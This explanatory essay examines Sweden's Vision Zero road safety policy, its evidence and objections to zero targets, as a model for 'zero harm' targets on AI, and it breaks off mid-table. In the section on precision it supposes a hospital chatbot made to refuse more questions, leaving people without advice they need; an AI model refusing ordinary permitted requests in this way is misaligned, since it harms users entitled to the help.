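# Vision Zero as a model for zero-harm targets on AI

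## What does Vision Zero require?

Vision Zero is a road safety policy that the Swedish parliament adopted in 1997. Its goal is that no one should die or be seriously injured in road traffic. Because people will go on making mistakes, the policy requires roads, vehicles and speeds to allow for them, and it gives the bodies that design the road system ultimate responsibility for this. Many other countries and cities have since adopted the policy, with mixed results. Some of them use the term "Safe System approach" for the wider method of designing roads, vehicles and speeds so that human mistakes do not kill.

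AI systems, like roads, harm people, and a target of "zero harm" is easy to announce. Sweden had to work out what such a target for its roads would require, and of whom, so Vision Zero is a reasonable place to start.

### How Sweden came to adopt it

Sweden had road safety goals long before Vision Zero. From 1982 parliament wanted the number of people killed and injured to fall continuously, and the risk to fall fastest for pedestrians and cyclists. Deaths nonetheless rose to 904 in 1989, then fell to 537 in 1996, according to Trafikutskottet's *Trafiksäkerhet m.m.*, a 1999 report by parliament's transport committee. Policy may have had little to do with the drop. In *The Vision Zero and its Consequences*, an English extract from the ministry memorandum that prepared the new policy, Belin, Johansson and colleagues (1997) attributed it mainly to traffic that had stopped growing and to fewer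 young drivers. They warned that deaths could rise again with the economy.

In the autumn of 1994 the Swedish Road Administration hired Claes Tingvall as its director of road safety. His predecessor, a psychologist, had built the agency's strategy around drivers' attitudes to risk. Tingvall came from the insurance company Folksam, where he had worked on injuries and child seats, and he thought about crashes in terms of what the human body can withstand.

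On 26 January 1995 Ines Uusmann, the new minister responsible for transport, visited the agency and asked how many deaths Sweden should have as its long-term target. Tingvall answered "Zero!" In *Vision Zero*, a chapter of a 2023 handbook on the policy, he recalls that the room went quiet until the minister said she would like to hear more. That evening the agency's director general told Tingvall that he did not expect a safety director who talked about zero to stay long. The director general left before Tingvall did, after a conflict with the minister.

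Tingvall warns that his account is a participant's memoir, not an objective history. In the handbook's next chapter, Matts-Åke Belin, who also worked on the policy, dates the minister's visit to the spring of 1995 but gives the same outline. Uusmann announced the idea publicly in August 1995. A task force of civil servants and Road Administration experts then drew up 28 topics for action, and the ministry sent a proposal to more than 100 organisations for comment. Most approved, but the state's transport research institute objected that the policy would upset the balancing of safety against other aims. Economists have made the same objection ever since.

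On 22 May 1997 the government submitted Bill 1996/97:137, "Vision Zero and the traffic-safe society", and parliament adopted it on 9 October. Every party backed the new goal, though the Greens also wanted sub-goals, including one for children. Supporting the bill required little immediate action because, according to Belin, other ministries had already had the concrete recommendations weakened and the bill postponed most of them. Tingvall is not sure that all members of parliament understood what they had voted for.

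Accounts of the wider movement's origins differ a little. The International Transport Forum's *Zero Road Deaths and Serious Injuries* (2016) traces the Safe System idea to Sweden and the Netherlands in the 1980s and 1990s, when long declines in road deaths were levelling out, though the figures above show that deaths in Sweden were falling fast just before the policy began. Tingvall traces the name "Safe System" to the Australian state of Victoria, where the head of the roads authority hated "Vision Zero" and staff chose a gentler name for the same thing.

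### What the goal covers

Belin and colleagues state the goal as "eventually no one will be killed or seriously injured within the road transport system". Parliament's version specifies deaths and serious injuries that result from traffic accidents, and adds that the design and workings of the road system must adapt to what the goal requires.

Tingvall and Haworth (1999) explain in *Vision Zero* that "seriously" here refers to injuries from which the victim does not physically recover within a certain period. Trafikverket, the agency that succeeded the Road Administration, refers to lifelong injury in its short statement *This is Vision Zero*. The goal therefore more or less excludes broken wrists that heal and crashes that only wreck cars.

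These exclusions are large. In the mid-1990s, around 600 people a year died on Swedish roads and 60,000 to 80,000 were injured, of whom 12,000 to 15,000 went to hospital. Property damage was the biggest single item in the social cost of crashes in 1995, at 5.7 billion kronor out of 14.8 billion. Belin and colleagues, whose memorandum gives these figures, still held that minor injuries and property damage were not an essential part of the safety problem.

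The goal also leaves out harm that traffic causes without a crash. The same memorandum mentions an estimate that vehicle emissions caused cancer in several hundred people in Sweden each year, the same order of magnitude as the number of deaths in crashes. This harm falls to environmental policy, and the memorandum only calls for road safety work to be coordinated with that policy.

Vision Zero has no deadline for reaching zero. Belin and colleagues thought it neither possible nor particularly meaningful to determine when Sweden would get there or at what cost, though in 1998 Parliament did set a date for a lesser target, which was to halve road deaths from their 1996 level by 2007. The goal was supposed to immediately change the question officials ask, from what they can do to what they must do. It rests on the moral claim that deaths and serious injuries on the roads can never be ethically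 acceptable. Tingvall and Haworth conclude from this that a road authority may not sacrifice lives for faster travel.

### The three rules of responsibility

Before 1997, Swedish law made road users responsible for nearly all of traffic safety. The Road Traffic Ordinance required them to show whatever attention and caution the circumstances called for to avoid an accident, but it placed no matching duty on the people who designed roads or cars. Tingvall and Haworth point out that under such a general duty, whenever a crash happens, at least one road user has by definition broken the rule and can be blamed under the law.

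The memorandum replaced this with three rules, which in slightly shortened form run as follows.

1. The designers of the road system always have the ultimate responsibility for its design, operation and use, and hence for how safe the whole system is.
2. Road users have to follow the rules that the designers set for using it.
3. If users fail to follow those rules because they lack knowledge, acceptance or ability, or if injuries occur, the designers must take further steps to prevent deaths and serious injuries.

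Parliament defines "designer" broadly, to include the public and private bodies responsible for roads, vehicles and transport services, as well as those responsible for regulation, education, surveillance, rescue and medical care. Trafikverket's *Vision Zero* lists road management bodies, vehicle manufacturers, legislators, commercial transport operators and the police. From here on, "system designer" means anyone who shapes how a system is built, run or regulated, as opposed to those who only use it.

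The third rule is unusual, and Tingvall recalls that it was so controversial that the sentence was in the draft on some days and gone on others. The first two rules alone would allow a designer to publish sensible instructions and blame whoever ignores them. The third makes the designer responsible for doing something more when people ignore the instructions. The word "acceptance" extends this to people who know the rule and refuse to follow it. At the time, fewer than 30% of the car occupants who died were wearing a seat belt. A road authority working under the old ordinance could tell people to wear one, but the third rule also requires somebody to change the car, and Tingvall's team proposed seat belt reminders in all new cars.

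Parliament's wording goes slightly further than the memorandum's because it requires designers to act where injuries occur or *risk* occurring, even if no one has been hurt yet.

Users still have duties under Vision Zero. Belin describes a chain of responsibility that starts with the designers and returns to them when users fall short. Being responsible for fixing a problem is different from being to blame for it. Tingvall describes a crash outside Stockholm in which a car, probably aquaplaning, hit the concrete foundation of a lamp post and five young people died. No one could fault the Road Administration for the deaths, but the policy implied that it should stop putting concrete beside a busy road. The regional director wanted an identical replacement, arguing that anything else would look like an admission of guilt and distress the staff. Tingvall objected, and the agency dropped the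 plan. The rules began as ethical guidance, and how far they became legal duties is a separate question.

### Survivable speeds

Guidance on what to build under the three rules came from injury research, above all from the American William Haddon, who had argued in the 1960s that crashes injure people when the body receives more kinetic energy than it can absorb. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a car at 50 km/h has about 2.8 times the energy it has at 30 km/h, and at 70 km/h about 5.4 times.

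Belin and colleagues set out the reasoning with two curves. The first, call it *f(v)*, shows how many people each year are in a crash of violence *v*, where violence might mean the sudden change in speed that a body undergoes. Most crashes are mild and a few are extremely violent. The second, *r(v)*, shows the risk that violence *v* does lasting damage to health, and it climbs from 0 to 100%. The memorandum only draws the curves, but the relation between them comes out as

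N = ∫ f(v) · r(v) dv

where *N* is the number of people who suffer serious harm. Preventing crashes or making them gentler moves the first curve to the left. Helmets, belts and better car bodies move the second to the right. Rescue services and hospitals can reduce what is left. Traditional safety work went mostly after the number of crashes, which is the area under *f*. Vision Zero makes *N* the thing to minimise, and *N* can fall while the number of crashes rises.

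From the second curve Tingvall and Haworth derive long-term maximum speeds for different kinds of road:

| What can collide there | Highest speed (km/h) |
| --- | --- |
| Cars and pedestrians | 30 |
| Cars, side-on, at intersections | 50 |
| Cars, head-on | 70 |
| No side or head-on collision possible | 100 or more |

The figures assume that the vehicle has the best design and that everyone in it wears a seat belt. Tingvall adds that the driver must be sober and keep to the speed limit. The figures hold only if all of these conditions are met.

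The speed limits are also less exact than a table suggests. Risk rises gradually with speed, so 30 km/h is a choice about how much risk to accept, and some pedestrians will die in collisions at lower speeds. Tingvall admits that the model, which his team presented in 1995, had problems with validation. It still gives road authorities a definite choice. If a town wants cars to pass a pedestrian crossing at more than 30 km/h, it must pay to separate the people from the cars. Otherwise, it must slow the cars down. Better roads and vehicles allow higher speeds, which is why Tingvall and Haworth call mobility a function of safety.

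### Why more crashes can be safer

Shortly before the minister's visit, Tingvall walked past a meeting room where a researcher was presenting results on roundabouts. Roundabouts cut the risk of death for people in cars by more than 90% compared with ordinary intersections, with or without traffic lights, but had little or no effect on crashes with minor injuries. Tingvall calls this perhaps the biggest eye-opener of his career, because the gain came from less severe crashes rather than fewer crashes. At a crossroads, a driver who misses a red light can hit another car side-on at full speed. At a roundabout, the same inattentive driver is going slowly and hits the other car at a shallow angle, an impact that the body of a modern car can handle.

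Suppose a crossing with traffic lights has 10 crashes a year, each with a 10% risk of serious injury, for an average of one serious injury a year. Suppose the roundabout that replaces it has 15 crashes a year, each with a 1% risk. Crashes rise by half, but expected serious injuries fall by 85%. An official who counted only crashes would call the roundabout a failure. Tingvall and Haworth say explicitly that a safe intersection may have more accidents than a less safe design.

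The 2+1 road applies the same thinking to head-on collisions. Sweden had more than 4,000 km of undivided roads 13 metres wide, where traffic ran fast and many people died. By the table above, nobody should drive faster than 70 km/h on such roads. Tingvall's team proposed to prevent head-on collisions without lowering the speed. They split the width into three lanes, alternated the middle lane between the two directions every one to three kilometres so that drivers could overtake, and ran a narrow fence of flexible wire rope between opposing traffic.

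Only 0.3% of the people living near the trial stretch were in favour of the barrier. When the road opened outside Gävle in June 1998, no regional director would come, so Tingvall opened it himself. Within a couple of weeks, several cars had hit the barrier, but no one was hurt. One driver, convinced the barrier had saved her life, sent the agency a cake. Tingvall reports that a year later more than 80% of Swedes wanted more such roads. Later research estimated that they reduced the risk of death by over 80%.

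Tingvall gives no count of all crashes before and after, so his story does not prove that the barrier caused more of them, though it would be no surprise if it had. A car that drifts over the centre line of an empty road usually hits nothing, whereas on a 2+1 road it hits the barrier. The story does show that a type of crash that used to kill people now mostly damages cars. Motorcyclists were the exception that worried the team, because they have no car body between them and the wire.

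### The view it replaced

Vision Zero does not deny that drivers make mistakes. Belin recounts that traditional safety work relied on research that traced about 90% of crashes to a human factor. Some versions of the claim put the figure as high as 95%. The remedy therefore seemed to be better behaviour, through training, campaigns and police checks.

The figure may well be right, but the conclusion could still be wrong. A crash has several causes, and the fact that driver error is among them in nearly every case doesn't show which cause is easiest to remove. Roger Johansson, who co-wrote the memorandum, later accepted the 95% figure but replied that 95% of the solutions lay in changing roads, streets or vehicles, though his second number reads more like a slogan than a measurement. Belin and colleagues give the example of single-vehicle crashes in which a car leaves the road. Cars leave the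 road for many reasons, but people are then hurt in a few well-defined ways, so it can be worthwhile to work on those.

There was also some evidence that urging road users to behave safely was not working. Trafikutskottet quotes the Road Administration's 1998 assessment of the national programme it had run since 1995. After three years, the parts aimed at road users' behaviour had produced almost no results, except on drink-driving. The agency thought this was probably because the measures were ineffective, since there had been enough money. It was hardly neutral, because it had a new policy to promote by then, but it was criticising its own work.

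Vision Zero's advocates most liked to compare roads with other kinds of transport. In the early 1990s, 5.8 car drivers died in Sweden for every billion kilometres travelled, compared with 0.07 people on the state railways and none on commercial airlines. Belin and colleagues argue that railways and airlines had long worked from the premise that no accident should cause serious injury, and that only roads relied on everybody making the right decision every time. They acknowledge that the parallel is weakened because trains and airliners have professional operators, while almost anyone can use a road.

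### Terms for AI, and what others have written

An AI developer builds a model, a deployer puts it into a product or service, and a user uses that product or service. If a bank adds another company's language model to its customer chat, that company is the developer, the bank is the deployer and the customer is the user. One firm can be both developer and deployer. Developers, deployers and regulators all count as system designers in the Swedish sense. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Because the harm may be slight, counting incidents is more like counting crashes than counting deaths.

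As of late 2026, there seems to be almost no published work that applies Vision Zero to AI outside driverless cars, so most comparisons have to be inferred from its use on roads. The closest work on AI draws on other sources. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies Ralph Nader's critique of the car industry in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) to AI (AUC is a measure of how well a classifier performs). It argues that reliability is not safety, because a system that causes harm is unsafe at any level of performance. Olof Palme, then a Swedish minister, arranged for the translation of Nader's book and later initiated Sweden's first road safety agency. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws seven lessons for AI from system safety, the branch of engineering that studies accidents in automated systems. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) instead applies AI to road safety, proposing AI-built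 crash simulations as a way to reach Vision Zero.

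## Did the zero target reduce road deaths?

Road deaths in Sweden have fallen by more than 60% since parliament adopted Vision Zero, but they had been falling at almost the same average rate before that. In most of the American cities that set a zero target (a goal of reducing a stated kind of harm to zero over time), deaths went up. The best evidence that a Vision Zero programme protected people comes from New York, and it is more about the measures the city took than the target it announced.

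### Sweden before and after 1997

Road deaths in Sweden peaked at 1,313 in both 1965 and 1966. By 1996, the last full year before the policy, they had fallen to 537. Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026), the official statistics, reports 203 deaths in 2025, the lowest number since the Second World War.

By those figures, deaths fell by an average of 2.9% a year from 1966 to 1996 and 3.3% a year from 1996 to 2025. From 1989 to 1996 they fell by 7.2% a year. The two long-run averages give little indication of when the policy began. They are crude, since they ignore changes in traffic and the first period starts from a peak. The decline might also have petered out without Vision Zero, and Swedish death counts cannot rule that out. But the choice of starting year clearly matters. *U.S. Vision Zero Cities* (Ferenchak, 2023) cites a 66% fall in Swedish deaths between 1990 and 2015, a period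 that starts seven years before parliament voted.

Sweden's interim targets are easier to check than the open-ended goal. The 2007 target amounted to about 270 deaths, and Sweden had 471. In 2009 parliament set a limit of 220 deaths for 2020, and Sweden recorded 204 that year, which was the first of the pandemic. The counting method had also changed, and the statistics have systematically excluded suicides since 2010. Trafikverket's *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024* reports 21 traffic suicides for 2024, fewer than usual. Adding even that number to the 2020 figure would bring it to 225, above the limit.

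Some accounts say Swedish progress stalled in 2013. Deaths have certainly fallen little since 2020. They were back up to 229 in 2023, and the record low of 203 in 2025 was only one below the 2020 figure. To meet the 2030 target of at most 133, deaths would have to fall by about 8% a year, whereas deaths per inhabitant have fallen by just under 5% a year since 2000.

One detail in the 2025 statistics fits the engineering account. Few people died on the roads with the highest speed limits, and deaths were most common on roads with limits of 70 and 80 km/h. We would expect this pattern from the reasoning about survivable speeds, because motorways keep oncoming cars apart and slower rural roads often don't. However, Trafikanalys does not adjust for how much traffic each kind of road carries.

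### Helsinki's year at zero

Helsinki had no traffic deaths from July 2024 to July 2025. *How Helsinki cut traffic deaths to zero with smart planning* (Heinz, 2025) describes the city, which has almost 690,000 inhabitants, as among the largest to achieve this. Heinz writes that Oslo had no traffic deaths in 2019, but Ferenchak reports one.

Helsinki's long decline in road deaths is better evidence than its year with none, because when a city has only a handful of deaths a year, chance helps decide which year has zero. Fakti's *No road deaths for a whole year* (2025) reports city estimates of an average of 30 deaths and around 1,000 injury crashes a year in the late 1980s, compared with 277 injury crashes in the latest year. City officials credit a long programme of street redesign and lower speeds. More than half of Helsinki's streets now have a 30 km/h limit, according to ROADPOL's *Helsinki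 Achieves Zero Road Deaths in 12 Months*. Statistics Finland's *Statistics on road traffic accidents 2025, December* gives a preliminary count of 180 deaths nationwide in 2025, one fewer than in 2024, so a sudden national improvement does not explain Helsinki's result.

### American cities and their deadlines

Chicago pledged in 2012 to eliminate traffic deaths, and by early 2020 at least 68 American cities had made a similar pledge. Unlike Sweden, they typically named a year, 5 to 15 years away. New York and San Francisco both promised zero by 2024, as CTPS, the transport planning staff for the Boston region, recorded in a memorandum. Federal crash records show how five of the early cities were doing as their dates approached:

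| City | Zero by | Deaths, 2008–2012 | Deaths, 2018–2022 | Change in deaths per resident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York | 2024 | 1,377 | 1,134 | −23.5% |
| San Francisco | 2024 | 165 | 174 | −2.8% |
| Washington | 2024 | 129 | 163 | +10.3% |
| Los Angeles | 2025 | 1,233 | 1,548 | +22.1% |
| Portland | 2025 | 141 | 266 | +68.8% |

All five dates have passed, and no city on the list reached zero. Washington had 52 deaths in 2023, its highest number in 16 years, and another 33 by August of its target year. Deaths in New York fell from 299 in 2013 to 200 in 2018. New York City's *Vision Zero Reimagined* (2026) calls the new plan a "reset" and allows another ten years to eliminate deaths and serious injuries.

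Ferenchak compared fatal crashes before and after 18 cities made Vision Zero pledges between 2012 and 2016, using data from 2007 to 2019. Fifteen cities got worse and three got better. The improvement was statistically significant only in New York and Chicago, and Chicago's death rate was rising again over the last four years of the data. Most of the cities had grown, so Ferenchak repeated the test with deaths per resident, and the results barely changed. This test uses population to approximate exposure, the amount of use against which harm is counted. Distance travelled might have been a better measure, but consistent figures did not exist for all the cities.

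Road deaths were rising in American cities generally, so before-and-after comparisons can understate any benefit of Vision Zero. Between 2008–2012 and 2018–2022, deaths per resident rose by 15% in 17 large cities that had adopted Vision Zero early, and by 40% in the other 83 of the 100 largest. But the early adopters also tended to be denser and richer, and such cities tend to have fewer road deaths anyway. Adjusting for density, income and the number of people who commute by car narrows the gap enough that chance could explain it.

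Only three of those 100 cities had a statistically significant fall. They were New York and two cities that were not early adopters, Henderson, Nevada (down 41%) and Santa Clarita, California (down 38%). Henderson and Santa Clarita have few deaths, and among 100 cities one or two are likely to show an apparent success by chance, so their results are weak evidence. Still, they make it harder to argue that only a zero target could have produced New York's fall.

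### Separating the programme from everything else

Road deaths can fall without a target because new cars protect their occupants better, hospitals save more of the injured, and a recession can keep young drivers off the road. A researcher can remove much of the effect of these factors by comparing the city that acted with a nearby place that did not, since people in both buy similar cars and live through the same recessions.

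Dragan, in *Major Traffic Safety Reform and Road Traffic Injuries*, did this for New York. The data were claims from 2009 to 2021 under Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, covering 65.6 million person-years. The comparison group was the surrounding counties, which had no such reforms. Leaving out the adjustments for differences between people, the model is

ln(injury rate) = α₀ + α₁·City + α₂·After + α₃·(City × After)

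*City* is 1 for New Yorkers and 0 for people in the other counties, and *After* is 1 once the programme has begun and 0 before. The term α₁ accounts for any permanent difference between the city and the other counties, and α₂ accounts for changes common to both. The estimated effect is exp(α₃). Suppose injuries fell by 10% in the city while they rose by 20% in the other counties. The effect is then 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75, a reduction of 25%, whereas a before-and-after comparison of the city alone would show a reduction of 10%.

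Dragan also found a 25% reduction in injuries, or 77.5 fewer people injured per 100,000 a year (95% confidence interval 57.6 to 97.4). Serious injuries fell too, with hospital admissions down by about 20% and traumatic brain injuries by about 30%. Medicaid saved around $90 million over the first five years. The estimate assumes that injuries in the city would have followed the suburban trend without the programme, which nobody can observe directly. The study also covers injuries among poorer residents, not deaths in the whole population. Even so, it is much stronger evidence than the national curves.

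The method can distinguish the effect of New York's programme from general trends, but not the effect of the zero target from the rest of the programme. The programme included lower speed limits, cameras, rebuilt streets and extensive ticketing, all of which a city could adopt without promising zero deaths. Isolating the target's effect would require comparing places that took the same measures with and without a zero target, but Vision Zero's claim is that the target makes officials take measures they would otherwise refuse.

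Whole countries are harder still to compare. Safer cars are partly an outside trend and partly something manufacturers are expected to provide under Vision Zero. Manufacturers sell the same cars abroad, which improves the figures of any country used for comparison. *Explaining the decline in fatal and serious injuries in Norway 2000-2019* (Elvik and Høye, 2022) reports that deaths in Norway, which adopted Vision Zero in 2001, fell by 68.6% between 2000 and 2019. In *Does empirical evidence support the effectiveness of the Safe System approach*, Elvik and Nævestad fitted statistical models to Norwegian data and found patterns consistent with an effect. They think it highly likely that the approach helped, but say their models do not support a causal interpretation.

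There is little research on Vision Zero's results, given how many places have copied the policy. In *Nullvisjonen og Safe System*, Nævestad, Hesjevoll and colleagues (2025) found 106 studies of Vision Zero and related approaches, but only seven dealt with results or potential results. Reported successes also need to be checked against data from more years. One of the studies they reviewed reports that Fremont, California, cut crashes by 45% in five years. Fremont had promised zero deaths by 2020, but federal records show 41 road deaths there in 2008–2012 and 54 in 2018–2022.

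### Did the cities adopt only the slogan?

Advocates blame the American failures on poor implementation. Streetsblog USA's *Where Cities Are Investing, Vision Zero Is Working* (2025) argues that too many places pass a commitment and write a plan but don't act on it. SWOV (2022), the Dutch road safety research institute, also notes that some adopters don't base their policy on the Safe System approach and concentrate on winning public support.

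Nævestad and colleagues cite a survey of larger American municipalities with Vision Zero initiatives, in which 59.3% had set a date for reaching zero deaths but only 4.7% had a system for regularly monitoring progress. A safety official in one city with a high death rate told interviewers that adopting the policy "felt like lip service". Staff in cities with high death rates also described wide, fast main roads, built up over decades, that a few small projects could hardly change.

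Any failure can be explained by saying that the city did too little. A fair test would measure the engineering separately from the deaths, for instance by counting the junctions and kilometres of street each city rebuilt every year. It would then compare the change in deaths in cities that rebuilt more with the change in similar cities that rebuilt less. If deaths fell no further in the cities that rebuilt more, that would be strong evidence against the explanation. It would also count against the explanation if deaths fell just as much in cities that only made the pledge.

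Ferenchak's study comes closest to this test, but it measures plans by counting words. Cities whose plans mentioned pedestrians and technology more often had better results for pedestrians, and those that wrote more about enforcement had worse results. Ferenchak warns that cities may not act on what they write. The share of residents who drove to work alone strongly predicted how a city fared, but the time since its pledge made no clear difference. So a dense city with good public transport may seem to follow Vision Zero faithfully partly because it was already dense.

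New York's experience during the pandemic is hard to explain by engineering alone. The city kept its new junctions in 2020, yet Dragan found that the reduction in injuries disappeared. But policing did change. Streetsblog NYC's *NYPD Enforcement, Now in Decline, Was Once a Key to Vision Zero* (2024) reports that city police had been writing 9,771 more tickets a month than their suburban counterparts, and during the pandemic wrote 9,715 fewer. The pandemic changed much else about driving, and Dragan offers lower ticketing only as a possible cause. City officials still seem to consider enforcement important, since the first goal of the city's 2026 plan is to remove dangerous drivers from the streets. Relying on enforcement is compatible with Vision Zero, since the Swedish definition counts the police as system designers too, but it is much less compatible with the idea that a well-built street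 makes enforcement unnecessary.

Norway has also applied Vision Zero only in part. Elvik, in *What would a road safety policy fully consistent with safe system principles*, estimates that full compliance with the principles would cut Norwegian deaths by another 50–70%. Nævestad and colleagues add that Norway's version does not clearly hold designers responsible when users break the rules on purpose, as Sweden's third rule does. Yet they also report that Norway had the fewest road deaths per inhabitant in Europe for nine years running. If partial implementation works in Norway, it can't fully explain the results in Los Angeles. Even with full compliance, a good number of deaths would remain under Elvik's estimate, which he calls conservative.

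### Zero targets in other fields

The road record is a reason to be optimistic about sustained zero-target programmes in other fields, including AI, and doubtful about announcements. Portland's road deaths nearly doubled around the time the city promised to eliminate them, so setting a target year isn't enough. Death statistics can't show whether a zero target makes officials bolder. Tingvall's account of the 2+1 roads suggests that such a target can, but he was one of the officials, so his account isn't independent.

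The successes in Sweden, Helsinki and New York also depended on having road safety measures with known effects, such as lower speeds and separated traffic, and on being able to count the people who were hurt. Another field may not have these advantages. Dragan could detect both the improvement in New York and its reversal because comparable injury claims existed for the city and its neighbours from five years before the programme began.

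## Is it reasonable to aim at zero when zero may never be reached?

Sweden has not reached zero road deaths and may never do so. Whether that makes zero a bad goal depends on what the goal commits people to do when someone is hurt anyway. "Zero" can mean at least three different things, and an objection that refutes one may not apply to another.

### A target, a rule and a limit

A zero target, such as Vision Zero, is a goal that people work toward over time and don't enforce case by case. A zero-tolerance rule requires a sanction or other response to every breach. A risk limit is the highest permitted probability of a stated harm over a stated period, so a risk limit of zero permits no chance of the harm.

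Suppose a hospital group offers its patients a medical chatbot. One night a man describes pressure in his chest, and the chatbot replies that he probably has indigestion. He goes to bed, has a heart attack, and survives with permanent heart damage.

Under a zero target, the injury is unacceptable, and the developer and the hospital group have to change something to prevent another. They might make the chatbot give the emergency number before any other advice whenever anyone mentions chest pain. The service can stay open while they make the change, and nobody has to be at fault.

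A zero-tolerance rule fixes the response to a violation in advance. A regulator might have to suspend a chatbot for 90 days, whether it had given its first dangerous answer in ten million or its tenth that week. Many American schools adopted such rules for weapons in the 1990s. One ten-year-old girl found a small knife that her mother had packed in her lunchbox for cutting an apple. She handed it straight to her teacher, and the school suspended her for bringing a weapon.

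If the risk limit is zero, the hospital group should never have launched the chatbot, because a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous answer breaches the limit in the first conversation. Over ten million conversations, the chatbot would give about ten such answers, and the chance of it giving none would be roughly 1 in 22,000. Risk limits above zero are common. Britain's workplace safety regulator has tentatively proposed that a yearly risk of death above one in a thousand must be reduced whatever the cost, and that a risk below one in a million needs no further reduction.

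### Does a goal have to be attainable?

The most common objection to Vision Zero is that a rational goal must be attainable, and zero road deaths is not. Two of the bodies that Sweden consulted before adopting the policy, the county council of Jämtland and the municipality of Täby, called it unrealistic. When researchers later interviewed 20 Swedish local politicians responsible for road safety, most thought the policy important but unrealistic. Some saw no point in an impossible vision, while others thought no other goal was morally acceptable.

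*The Vision Zero Handbook* (Edvardsson Björnberg, Hansson and colleagues, 2023) includes a chapter that reviews the arguments against the policy. However, Tingvall is one of the handbook's four editors, and two of the others co-wrote the chapter, so it makes sense to read the critics' own texts where possible. In the preface, the editors answer the charge that the policy is unrealistic by pointing to places where the approach has reduced deaths. But the approach's results are mixed, and reducing deaths doesn't show that zero is attainable.

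The second premise is probably true. Tingvall and Haworth themselves describe the end product as a "virtually safe" system. In *Ethics and road safety policy*, a report for Norway's Institute of Transport Economics, Elvebakk (2005) observes that nobody considers it realistic to eliminate road deaths altogether, even in the long term. Defenders of the goal therefore have to reject the first premise. They argue that a goal need only be approachable, meaning that people can get closer to it and can tell that they have.

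Aiming at zero seems reasonable even if zero may never be reached. Police forces will never end murder, but none of them aims for ten murders next year. The campaign to eradicate polio had not succeeded by 2018, but cases had fallen from about 350,000 in 1988 to 33 recorded that year. Experts can also be wrong about what is attainable. The World Health Organization dismissed a plan to eradicate smallpox as unrealistic in 1953, and the last case occurred in 1978. But smallpox was unusually vulnerable because the virus can survive only in humans, and road crashes and AI failures have no such weakness.

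Psychological research on goals supports the defence less than one might expect, because it does not show that the zero itself motivates anyone. Harder goals tend to make people try harder, but only under certain conditions, one of which is that they are able to reach the goal. When a goal is too far off, people may give up. The research therefore supports giving the people doing the work nearer targets, as Sweden has done with its interim limits on deaths.

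Elvebakk objects that wanting to eradicate serious accidents differs little from wanting to reduce them as much as possible, because "either way, the best one can do is one's best". If she is right, a target of zero is harmless but adds nothing. Allsop (2016), in *Vision Zero is flawed, but we should harness its spirit*, thinks it could do harm, because talk of eliminating deaths may distract from the more pressing work of continuing to reduce them. The American cities that made a pledge and then failed to monitor progress are consistent with his worry, although they might have neglected the work without a pledge too.

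### Compromising before or after

The best answer to Elvebakk is that, under a target of zero, the deaths officials could not prevent still count as a failure to meet the goal. In some fields, governments compromise before setting the goal. A finance ministry might work out how low unemployment can go without causing other economic problems, and aim for that level. Once it gets there, it has succeeded, even though people are still out of work. In other fields, such as workplace safety, governments aim for the state everyone would want and compromise afterwards. Officials still run out of money, but what they leave undone counts as a shortfall.

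A country might have 1,000 unguarded railway crossings, at which trains kill five people a year in total. Gates cost €1 million per crossing and last 30 years, so they would prevent 150 deaths for €1 billion, or about €6.7 million per death. If the transport ministry values preventing a death at €3 million, the gates will fail a cost-benefit analysis, which converts every effect into money and compares the totals. By that analysis, five deaths a year is the right number, in the sense that spending more to reduce it would be a mistake. Under a zero target, the ministry may also decline to buy the gates this year, but it keeps the crossings on its list of unsolved problems.

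Suppose somebody then designs a gate that costs €400,000. The cost per death prevented falls to about €2.7 million, and a competent analyst would approve it too. So the two approaches differ less in which gates get approved than in whether anyone has the job of looking for a cheaper one. The wire barrier on Sweden's 2+1 roads is a real example of such a find, since it prevented head-on collisions without widening the road.

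Tingvall and Haworth list as an ethical rule of Vision Zero that "Life and health can never be exchanged for other benefits within the society". Critics often take the policy to mean that safety overrides everything else. Elvebakk, who quotes the rule correctly, objects that this would put a piece of life-saving equipment ahead of any amount of better housing or schools. Defenders reply that the critics misread the policy, since it has never required a country to close its roads. But the rule does have that meaning if taken literally, and is then indefensible. A weaker version is worth defending, in which officials will make trade-offs but should treat each one as temporary. Even this version means little if nobody revisits a trade-off for 30 years, because it is then much the same as a permanent one.

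### How precise is zero?

Another objection is that Vision Zero is too vague to guide anyone. A goal can specify a direction, an extent, a deadline and who must act. Vision Zero clearly specifies the direction (fewer deaths and serious injuries) and the extent (until there are none). It deliberately sets no deadline. Interim targets can add deadlines, though the American cities show that a deadline alone achieves little.

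Vision Zero is clear in principle about who has to act, but much less clear in practice. Norway adopted the same vision, yet Elvebakk reports that its transport minister still wanted road safety work to focus mainly on "people, and people's behaviour", which is close to the view Sweden had adopted Vision Zero to replace. If two governments can endorse the same goal and disagree about who is responsible for meeting it, the goal needs more detail.

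Elvebakk also points out that pursuing the goal protects some people more than others. An authority trying to minimise deaths will spend its money on busy roads, where each krone protects more people, leaving those who drive on quiet roads at higher risk. This inequality would vanish at zero, because nobody would be at risk, but it lasts as long as the goal is out of reach. The developer of a medical chatbot would likewise have to choose whether to fix dangerous answers first in English or in a language with few speakers.

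"Zero harm from AI" is a much less precise target than Vision Zero because it doesn't establish which changes count as moving toward zero. If a hospital group makes its chatbot refuse more questions, fewer people will get dangerous advice, but more will go without advice they need. Unless the target specifies which harms count, nobody can tell whether the change is progress.

### Can safety cost more lives than it saves?

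The most serious objection is that spending enough to eliminate one cause of death could increase deaths overall. Elvik, in *Can injury prevention efforts go too far?* (1999), made the case with Norwegian figures. In outline:

1. The aim of eliminating traffic deaths is an application of a more general aim, to minimise deaths from all causes.
2. Safety measures that cost more than they are worth economically make a country poorer.
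3. Poorer people die earlier, so a large enough loss of income causes one additional death somewhere in the population.
4. If a road safety programme costs enough, these additional deaths will outnumber the traffic deaths it prevents.

Elvik designed a hypothetical programme that would cut Norwegian road deaths from about 300 a year to about 90. His estimates of the income loss that causes one additional death ranged from 25 million to 317 million kroner. At the lowest figure, the programme would cause about 1,355 deaths a year through lost income and prevent 210, a net increase of 1,145.

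The calculation amounts to

net change in deaths = C / L − D

where *C* is the yearly loss of income, *L* is the loss that causes one death, and *D* is the number of traffic deaths prevented. Elvik's result implies that *C* is about 33.9 billion kroner (1,355 × 25 million). Putting other values of *L* into the same formula gives very different answers:

| Income loss per additional death (million kroner) | Additional deaths a year | Net change in deaths a year |
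| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 1,355 | +1,145 |
| 161 | 210 | 0 |
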